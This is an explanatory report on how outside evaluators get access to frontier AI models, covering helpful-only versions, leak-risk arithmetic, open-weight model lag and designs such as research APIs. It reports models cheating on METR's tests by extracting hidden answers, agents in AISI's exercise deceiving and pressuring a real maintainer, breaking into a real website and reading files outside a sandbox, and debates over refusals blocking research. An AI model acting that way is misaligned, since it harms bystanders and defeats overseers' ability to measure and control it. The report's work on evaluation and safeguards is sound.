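In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had tested through an API. OpenAI provided both the final version and a "railfree" version, which presumably had reduced safeguards, along with access to the raw chain of thought. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The main difficulty was that the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

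Even with lower safeguards, METR did not consider either time-horizon number reliable. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that judgment partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says it did not change any conclusions because of the company's review.

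In September 2026, Anthropic said that external evaluators test its models with harmlessness training, without it, or both. But Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an experienced evaluator, test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites people who spoke to the Financial Times.

There is less evidence about Google. It let METR use its most capable internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, but those models were not necessarily helpful-only. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google, says developers may choose the timing and depth of outside tests based on the model, its intended use and the assessor's qualifications.

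The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives evaluators a stronger basis for requesting versions without safety training. Developers that sign it promise evaluation teams adequate access, including, "as appropriate", access to "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". One example it gives is a helpful-only version, "if it exists". They must also consider the risks to the model's security and protect the evaluations accordingly.

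This wording is useful because it refers to a particular version of the model, not just to "deep" access. But a developer can dispute what is appropriate, and the clause does not clearly require a developer without a helpful-only version to create one. An evaluator might then get a model with its filters off, as SecureBio did, and run into the same refusals.

### What can go wrong in an outside test

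A dishonest evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, and so could anyone who stole the evaluator's login. An ordinary account would be much less useful to them, because they would first have to get past the safeguards. A short access period, like the week SecureBio had, gives a thief less time but also limits the testing.

Keeping records of what evaluators ask would help a developer investigate misuse, but evaluators often want to keep their questions secret because a test loses its value if a model has seen the answers in training. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to put its private questions to Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days. OpenAI has offered evaluators zero data retention where they need it, which protects the questions but leaves less evidence if someone later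 suspects misuse.

In the incidents made public in the summer of 2026, though, the models themselves caused the problems. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two cases in which its models had exceeded the intended limits of outside hacking tests run with reduced safeguards.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers an exercise of 122 runs with seven models, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions included reusing a login token that another company's agent had left in public view.

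AISI had left the agents online so they could download tools, but had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving real people. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within scope. The behaviour began on July 25, but AISI's general security monitoring did not detect it until July 28. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour.

In the other case, Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site through what seemed to be a basic security flaw, then used login details it found. Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents tied to Irregular's testing, according to SecurityWeek.

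AISI describes switching off filters outside the models, not removing their safety training, and the remaining training did not keep the agents within bounds. So withholding helpful-only versions would not have prevented its incident. Filters might have prevented it, but filters strict enough to stop the attacks would probably also have blocked much of the hacking exercise. Better isolation would have protected bystanders while still letting AISI measure what the models could do. But isolation can also fail. In a later external test, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

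AISI is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access or lower safeguards, and what it expects for isolation, login details, monitoring and when to stop a test.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out stricter requirements, but for the company's own research. Work that runs untrusted code must have stronger isolation, and network controls should prevent a single breach from opening a path to the internet. Detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alert. OpenAI estimates that monitoring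 adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI could also apply much of this monitoring to outside tests, because the model would still run on its servers. But it can't isolate the test environment the same way when that environment runs on the evaluator's computers. A developer could reasonably require evaluators to meet an isolation standard before they test a helpful-only model with tools, and require less of those who only ask the model questions.

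### Could evaluators do without it?

The developer could run the evaluator's test itself. This keeps the unprotected model inside the company and suits expensive experiments. OpenAI did the harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss itself and asked outsiders to review its methods and results. It made changes in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their other recommendations.

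This arrangement works less well for open-ended tests, because an expert often chooses the next question after seeing the last answer, and a fixed list rules that out. The evaluator also has to hand over its secret questions and trust the developer to try hard enough to get dangerous answers from its own model.

When evaluators work at the developer's offices, the developer controls the login and the test environment, and the evaluators can still change their tests as they go. OpenAI has begun hosting outside teams for longer periods. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the AI research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months there. Both teams will study alignment, so these projects don't yet show that on-site testing works for dangerous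 abilities.

A model can still take harmful actions when evaluators work on site. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment during an evaluation for which the company had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off. Travelling to an office could also be difficult for a small team that needs many specialists for a few hours each.

Evaluators can also try to get round the model's refusals. According to OpenAI's playbook, AISI's experts found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. That was strong evidence of a weakness in the safeguards. But if evaluators fail to find a jailbreak, they still won't know what the model can do, and searching takes time, which is a serious problem when access lasts a week.

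None of these alternatives replaces a helpful-only model when refusals leave most of a test unanswered, but evaluators don't need one for every test. They could first run the test with the filters for the relevant subject turned off and count the refusals. If the model refuses 5% of the questions, little uncertainty remains and the developer has little reason to share a more dangerous version. If it refuses most of them, as GPT-5.5 did on much of ABLE, the evaluator should get a helpful-only version. The developer could keep the filters for other subjects on, since someone testing for biological risks doesn't need help with hacking.

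### When safeguards block safety research

Safety researchers also run into safeguards when they use models as assistants. In an online discussion in mid-2026, one said safeguards against hacking had become a huge problem for research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. The problem affected Claude Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 seemed to refuse a wider range of work. Another participant found Fable 5 unusable for some research on how models learn, even when the research involved only toy models. A METR employee said working permanently under Fable 5's safeguards would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research.

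Others doubted the problem was so widespread. One participant had not seen outside safety researchers complain that refusals were blocking their work, and expected safeguards to matter less than delays in releasing the strongest models. Another had used about two million tokens for research on the inner workings of small models without any blocks, though only with carefully neutral wording. These few experiences suggest that researchers can't easily predict which requests will get through, but they don't show how often safeguards obstruct research.

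Anthropic acknowledges that its filters block some harmless work and says it is being deliberately cautious while it improves them. It also says Fable 5.1 triggers fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. For security work, researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. One participant in the discussion knew of no equivalent program for safeguards on AI research, and another suspected that Anthropic's blocks there had more to do with competition than with safety.

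An exemption for verified researchers would solve most of these problems without a helpful-only model. Someone studying how a small model learns needs the filters to stop wrongly flagging the work as dangerous, but doesn't need a model that will also help design a pathogen.

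## How much risk does outside access add to the risk developers already run?

A developer that refused every outside researcher could still lose its model or its secrets. Employees can copy files, contractors can leave a folder open, customers can distil a model through ordinary accounts, and intruders can get in through a supplier's software. Outside access should therefore be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to those the developer already runs.

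Marginal risk depends on who already has the same access. A researcher who sends prompts to a public model can do only what a paying customer can, so the added risk is close to zero. Some customers get looser safeguards. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that these include vetted security professionals in a programme that Anthropic expanded in October 2026. An evaluator with similar permissions adds one more person to that group. But an unreleased model has no customers, and customers can't read a closed model's activations or download its weights. For those kinds of access, the right comparison is with the developer's own staff.

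### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues published the Access–Risk Matrix, a table of what could go wrong with each type of access an evaluator might get. Thirty-nine experts from AI developers, evaluators, cybersecurity, government and civil society gave input.

The matrix covers seven categories of security risk, including theft, jailbreaks and accidental exposure. "Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a developer trains its models to build a similar one. "Model manipulation" means altering the model, for example by planting a backdoor. "Credential compromise" is the theft of an evaluator's login, and "access persistence" means that someone exploits an evaluator's access after the work has ended. An eighth column, "weaponisation", covers a possible result of the others, the use of the model to cause real harm.

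A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps an attacker but is not the primary mechanism. A low rating means the access contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. Some combinations are marked not applicable in the matrix and have no rating.

| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
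|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Jailbreaks | Theft, weaponisation, stolen logins, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Reading internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, weaponisation, stolen logins | None |
| Writing to internals | Manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, lingering access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen logins | None |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | None | Jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen logins, lingering access | Manipulation |
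| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen logins | Jailbreaks |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks, stolen logins | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Connected tools and systems | Lingering access | Jailbreaks | None |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreaks |

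Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals carries the most risk, because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour directly. They give it four high ratings, more than any other type of access. But the danger to the public depends on which copy of the model the evaluator can change. If the developer provides a separate copy and deletes it afterwards, a backdoor planted in it never reaches customers. The evaluator could still misuse that copy in the meantime.

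They also conclude that every type of access carries some risk. Even an evaluator who can only send queries may find a jailbreak, and an intruder can use a minor account to learn about a system before attacking something more valuable. They place querying and evaluation data among the least risky types overall, but don't explain how they combined the ratings. Configuration has no high ratings, while querying and evaluation data have one each.

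### What the ratings leave out

The matrix rates how much each type of access matters to a given attack, not the marginal risk of granting that access. Access can get a high rating even if the attack is unlikely or would do little damage. The ratings also don't subtract the risk from people who already have the same access. For example, querying gets a high rating for jailbreaks, but if a million customers can already query a model, one more person looking for jailbreaks adds very little risk.

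Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. They included citations to show how strong the evidence for each risk was, but the columns for stolen logins and lingering access have none. Both are well-known problems in ordinary cybersecurity, so the ratings may well be right, but the matrix gives no evidence of how often either problem arises in AI evaluations. It also marks stolen logins as not applicable to connected tools and systems, although an earlier table in the paper lists them as a risk of that access.

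Google supported the project and has a direct interest in how much access outsiders get to its models. But one of Hurel and colleagues' main recommendations is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, so the paper does not read like an argument for keeping evaluators out.

A more serious gap is that the paper focuses on what people do, deliberately or by accident, and mostly leaves out models that misbehave on their own. A developer that relied only on the matrix could check every evaluator's login and still miss the kind of internet connection that let models cause harm in the outside hacking tests disclosed in August 2026.

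The paper's examples also provide little evidence about evaluators. It illustrates each of the eight columns with a real case, and only the LLaMA leak clearly began with access for outside researchers. Other cases involve a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres, and an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone. In another, attackers stole login tokens from the chatbot supplier Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of its customers' data.

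### A leak calculation with assumed numbers

A simple model shows what determines the added risk. Say a developer has 1,000 employees with access to some secret, and each has a 0.01% chance of causing a leak in a given year. If p is that chance and N is the number of employees, and M outsiders each have a chance q, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ × (1 − q)ᴹ

With no outsiders, the result is about 9.5%. The table shows what happens when outsiders get the same access.

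| Who has access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 employees | 9.5% |
| The employees and 200 equally reliable outsiders | 11.3% |
| The employees and 200 outsiders who are ten times less reliable | 25.9% |
| The employees and six outsiders who are ten times less reliable | 10.1% |

In the second row, the marginal risk is 1.8 percentage points. It rises to more than 16 points if each outsider is ten times as likely to cause a leak. But a team of six, the size of the one Apollo Research is sending to OpenAI, adds only about half a point even at that higher rate. When the individual chances are small, the outsiders' contribution depends mostly on M × q, so a developer can limit it by admitting fewer people or by making each one less likely to cause a leak.

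The result also depends on how many employees already have the same access. Most of a developer's staff don't need to copy the weights. If only 50 employees can do so, their combined chance of a leak is about 0.5% a year. Giving copies to 200 equally reliable outsiders raises that to about 2.5%, five times as high. Those outsiders would account for most of the risk to the weights, even though they would add little to the risk of leaking something the whole company knows. So even if outsiders are as trustworthy as employees, the added risk may not be small.

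None of these probabilities comes from data. The model also counts every leak equally, although a leaked test result does far less harm than a leaked copy of the weights.

### When the leaks are not independent

The formula multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the leaks are independent, meaning that one person's leak doesn't make anyone else's more or less likely. In practice, people share offices and computers and face the same attackers, so their leaks are unlikely to be independent.

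Suppose the 200 less reliable outsiders all work through one server, and a break-in there is the only way any of them could cause a leak. If the chance of a break-in is 0.1%, each outsider still has a 0.1% chance of being involved in a leak. But because there is now one possible event instead of 200 separate ones, the total risk is about 9.6% instead of 25.9%. The drawback is that a single break-in could expose everything all 200 people had.

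Attackers also choose their targets. A spy who would have bribed an employee might bribe an evaluator instead, in which case the evaluator's access changes how the attack happens more than it changes the total risk. But an attacker who had given up on a well-protected developer might try again if an evaluator offered an easier way in.

Outsiders can also change how likely employees are to cause a leak. Staff have to set up accounts, answer questions and decide what they may share, and they can make mistakes in any of these tasks. If this extra work doubled each employee's chance of causing a leak, adding 200 equally reliable outsiders would bring the total chance of a leak to about 19.7% instead of 11.3%. Outside access could also reduce the risk from employees, if preparing for visitors led the developer to fix weaknesses that its own staff could have exploited.

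Developers already need to protect against dishonest or careless employees. An interface that stops an employee from copying the weights can also stop an outside evaluator, so better internal security should also reduce the risk that outside access adds.

### Three cases from October 2026

Three cases that became public in October 2026 show how varied the existing risk is.

In the first, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours, as Chowdhary reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (2026). The agents got in through third-party software, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). They reached information including pay details and internal Slack messages. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights,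 source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards. Cathedral's staff were outside researchers, but their access was not the kind that model evaluators request. The weakness was in business software, so refusing to let evaluators study Claude would not have fixed it.

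In the second case, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. If the accusation is true, the person trying to record OpenAI's private discussions was someone it had already let into the building. No outside researcher appears in the public account.

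The third case is harder to classify. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

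The link to METR comes from Korbak, who says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with the evaluator. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

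Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing in an open letter published on October 8, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models easy to monitor, and says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to the letter, OpenAI had given Wang access to the executive's email for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove that access when she asked. The letter says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also deny being the source of a news story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

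Even if OpenAI is right, the people it accuses were employees. Nothing it has said publicly suggests that METR leaked or misused anything. But Korbak's account points to a drawback of outside access that the simple formula leaves out, because employees have to decide what to tell the evaluators, sometimes before the company has settled its rules. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would make employees less likely to disclose something improperly or, out of caution, to withhold something an evaluator needs.

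They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its recent safety commitment. On the public evidence, the dismissals would be a poor reason to cut evaluators' access, because OpenAI has not accused the evaluators of anything.

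### What the public record can't settle

So the October cases include no known theft or leak of a model by an outside evaluator. That is mildly reassuring, but the record is too incomplete to show that evaluators are safe. Hurel and colleagues note that no comprehensive framework exists for publicly reporting the misuse and exploitation of AI models, and that disclosure remains limited. A developer may not notice a theft, or may choose not to announce it. Cathedral told people about its intrusion, which a spy would not have done.

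Even a complete record would need to be very long to support the 0.01% figure used above. Suppose outside evaluators had worked for a total of 500 person-years without causing a single leak. If their chances were constant and independent, the highest yearly rate consistent with that record at 95% confidence would be

1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

or 60 times the assumed rate for employees. Showing that the rate was no higher than 0.01% would take about 30,000 person-years without a leak. Outside evaluation is far too new and too small for that, so developers will have to judge most of the risk from their security controls and what each person could take.

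Better reporting could still reveal large differences between groups. Hurel and colleagues recommend collecting data from real evaluations and using it to revise the matrix. That data would be useful for measuring marginal risk only if developers reported how many outsiders had each type of access, for how long, and how many security incidents followed, along with the same figures for their own staff and contractors.

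## Do strong open-weight models weaken the case for access to closed ones?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect its internals and retrain it. If open models were as capable as closed ones, researchers could study those instead, which would weaken the case for access to closed models. But access to closed models would also be less dangerous, which would strengthen the case, because a criminal could already download something just as useful. Both arguments depend on how far open models trail closed ones, and in which subjects.

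### Three months behind, or eight?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the strongest open-weight model about three months behind closed models on December 3, 2026. Raschka looked for the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as high on a general index of ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

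A lag counted this way grows each day until a better open model comes out. When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. The count also leaves out unreleased closed models. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so an unreleased model that an evaluator tests may be more than three months ahead of Kimi.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) borrows a method from exam design. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

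p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) estimates models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the test results, then checks when American models reached the same ability as the model being evaluated. In May 2026, it gave the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance, and if DeepSeek's model has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have about a 58% chance.

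CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the model matched others that were only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that developers could not see. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found, across 17 tests, that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The private results deserve more weight because developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can end up in the training data.

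The research organisation Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly longer than the three months it had found the previous October. The gap may be this small partly because some open-weight models are distilled from closed ones. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and if that is right, better protection against distillation could widen the gap.

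### Why the gap depends on the subject

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with three closed ones: Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best closed score |
|---|---|---|
| School competition maths (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
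| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Turning a known software flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The maths test was too easy to show whether GLM-5.2 had caught up in mathematics, because every model got nearly everything right. On the two harder tests, which involve long practical tasks, the best closed model scored about two or three times as high as GLM-5.2.

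The lag was also larger on longer tasks in tests by the UK's AISI. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, but on longer exercises it matched only one from November 2025. That put it four to seven months behind. In everyday use, according to an article in the newsletter Interconnects AI, open models handle long inputs less well and their agents need restarting more often. In visual reasoning, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly.

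A model can therefore be close to the frontier overall but much further behind in a dangerous subject. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models.

In the most recent hacking comparison, published by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the strongest open model in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160 on Epoch AI's hacking index. That put it between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162), or about six to seven months behind the frontier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. Some scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points means little.

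### Can researchers study an open model instead?

Using open models in place of closed ones is much more practical than it was in 2023. A researcher with an open model needs nobody's permission and can keep the same version for as long as the work takes.

Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to study how quickly attackers could exploit security fixes. When programmers publish a fix for a browser, an attacker can read it to find the flaw before users receive the update. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Epoch's researchers did not have to persuade a developer to switch off its filters.

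If GLM-5.3 can build these attacks, closed models with much higher hacking scores can very probably build them too once their safeguards are off. But if GLM-5.3 had failed in that experiment, it would have been weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra would also fail.

Methods often carry over from open models to closed ones. Fine-tuning removed refusals from both Llama 2 and GPT-4, and prompts found using the gradients of open models also worked on closed ones. Steering, which academics have used on open models, also changed the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview. In each case, someone had to test the method on the closed model to learn whether it carried over. Outsiders could test the first two methods through an API, but only Anthropic could test steering.

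Exact figures are less likely to carry over to frontier models. Che and colleagues tested unlearning only on versions of one fairly small Llama model. Their results are a good reason to run the same test on a frontier model, but can't be used to predict its score.

Findings about safeguards are the least likely to carry over from open models to closed ones, because each developer builds its own safeguards. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building an attack. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but never worked on the Claude models tested. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's model with its own, so it would be useful for outside researchers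 to check the Claude result, which they could not do by studying GLM-5.3.

A safety test of one model may not cover another, even a closely related one. Toh and Jain argue that a test of an open model does not apply to the versions other people derive from it, because those people may have removed its safeguards, merged it with another model or connected it to tools. A test of one company's model is even weaker evidence about another company's model.

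An open model may not help with questions about training either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. A researcher with a complete copy of the weights may therefore still lack the records needed to learn how a behaviour arose. The developer of a closed model has those records and could show them to an evaluator.

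Measuring the gap between open and closed models requires access to the closed ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but it tested the three American models through APIs, using versions with external filters switched off. Leaving the filters on could have made GLM-5.2 look closer to the frontier than it was.

So researchers who develop methods can do most of their experiments on open models and request access to a closed one only to confirm the result, which should make their requests shorter and more specific. Open models are less useful to evaluators who have to judge a particular closed model. Someone deciding whether GPT-6 Astra is safe to release, for example, still needs access to that model.

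### Does access add less risk when others can download a similar model?

Open models reduce the marginal risk of access, but only for abilities that open models already have.

Suppose an evaluator asks OpenAI for a helpful-only version of GPT-5.4 to test its hacking ability. A criminal who wanted such a model could download GLM-5.3, which scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index, and remove its refusals, so the evaluator's access would add little to the risk of cyberattacks. This doesn't hold for GPT-6 Astra, which scores 11 points higher than GLM-5.3. An evaluator who leaked or misused a helpful-only version of it would give attackers a more capable model than any they could download.

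Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete attacks on its own. Epoch AI scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. Both claims can be true, because two models may be able to build an attack while one succeeds more often or against harder targets. A developer deciding whether an open model makes access to Mythos Preview safer should compare the two on the relevant tasks, since an average score could hide a large difference on the most dangerous one.

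Each subject also needs its own comparison. In biology, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct, so this finding does not show that access to a closed model's biology knowledge would add little risk. If GLM-5.2's instructions are wrong, a closed model that can give correct ones could still add risk.

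The misuse risk from access to a closed model falls as open models catch up with it. At the recent pace, an open model would match today's best closed models within a year. This helps academics whose work doesn't depend on having the newest model. It helps evaluators much less, because they need to test a model before release, when it is most likely to be ahead of anything people can download.

This reasoning applies better to deliberate misuse than to accidents. A criminal who can't get a closed model may use an open one instead, so refusing access prevents little harm. But an agent that escapes from an evaluator's test can hurt someone who would otherwise have been left alone. In July, agents in the UK institute's hacking exercise acted against real people, and the availability of a comparable open model would not have made this less serious for the programmer they targeted. Evaluators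 need good isolation for these tests even when the model isn't unusually capable.

### The dispute over open release

The comparison with open models also lets the least cautious developer set the standard. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, but only for two weeks. Once the weights are out, every other developer can say that its own model of similar strength adds little risk. When OpenAI's researchers tested gpt-oss, they warned that many small additions could still add up to a dangerous model.

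In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. According to Toh and Jain, who want to keep frontier weights from public download, it recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and act as they improved.

People still disagree about how much harm the stronger models of 2026 have done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. By October 30, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was nervous about it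 and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

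Developers don't need to settle this dispute before deciding on research access. If Lambert's original claim was right and even a public release of Mythos would have done limited damage, giving a few supervised evaluators access would have done far less. If the critics are right, developers should be especially careful with abilities that no downloadable model has yet. But refusing evaluators a model no stronger than GLM-5.3 would not stop anyone from downloading and using GLM-5.3.

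Open models do much less to reduce worries about trade secrets. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, but a rival can't learn from that how Anthropic trained Fable 5.1, and Anthropic may be using the same methods on its next model. An older closed model's raw reasoning could also still be useful for distillation. A developer can reasonably limit what evaluators see or keep for these reasons. It should then say that it is protecting its business, because the risk of misuse is no longer much of a reason to refuse access to a closed model that open ones have clearly overtaken.

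## Can technical controls allow deep study without handing over the model?

Outsiders can study a model in depth without holding a copy, as long as someone or something else runs their experiments and returns only the results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that academics now largely agree on this, but that developers have implemented much less than is possible. There are three main designs:

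| Design | Who holds the weights | What the researcher submits | What comes back | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | The developer, on its own servers | Requests for approved operations, or code for approval | Results such as probe scores and steered answers | The researcher's test, to the developer; the weights, if enough raw activations get out |
| Supervised room | The developer, on its own premises | Experiments run on the developer's computers | Notes and files that staff have cleared | The researcher's test, and anything the researcher remembers |
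| Secure enclave | The developer, plus a temporary copy inside sealed hardware | Encrypted test questions and code | Results that both sides agreed to release | Secrets hidden in those results, or exposed by a flaw in the enclave |

### A research API for internals

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can detect that it is being tested. The evaluator sends 10,000 labelled prompts and requests a probe trained on one layer. The server trains the probe and returns one score per prompt, so the activations never leave the server. To steer the model, the evaluator would specify a direction and a strength, and get back the altered answers.

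This already works on very large open models. *vLLM-Lens*, a software library from the UK's AISI, can read and change activations while a model runs. It completed a test evaluation in under four and a half minutes on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, and in about two minutes on a model with 27 billion. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, hosts open models so that researchers without the hardware can run such experiments remotely.

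Deciding which operations to allow is therefore a bigger obstacle than size. vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Researchers who want something else have to extend it or use another tool, and on a closed model they would have to ask the developer. A fixed set of operations is fairly easy to secure, but it won't include new research methods.

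The developer could instead accept any code it has read and approved. This gives researchers much more freedom but shows the developer exactly what they are testing.

### A supervised room

Researchers can visit the developer, work on its computers in a supervised room and leave with only what staff have cleared. They can change an experiment as they go, without waiting for someone to add a function to an API. This arrangement requires little new technology but takes a lot of staff time.

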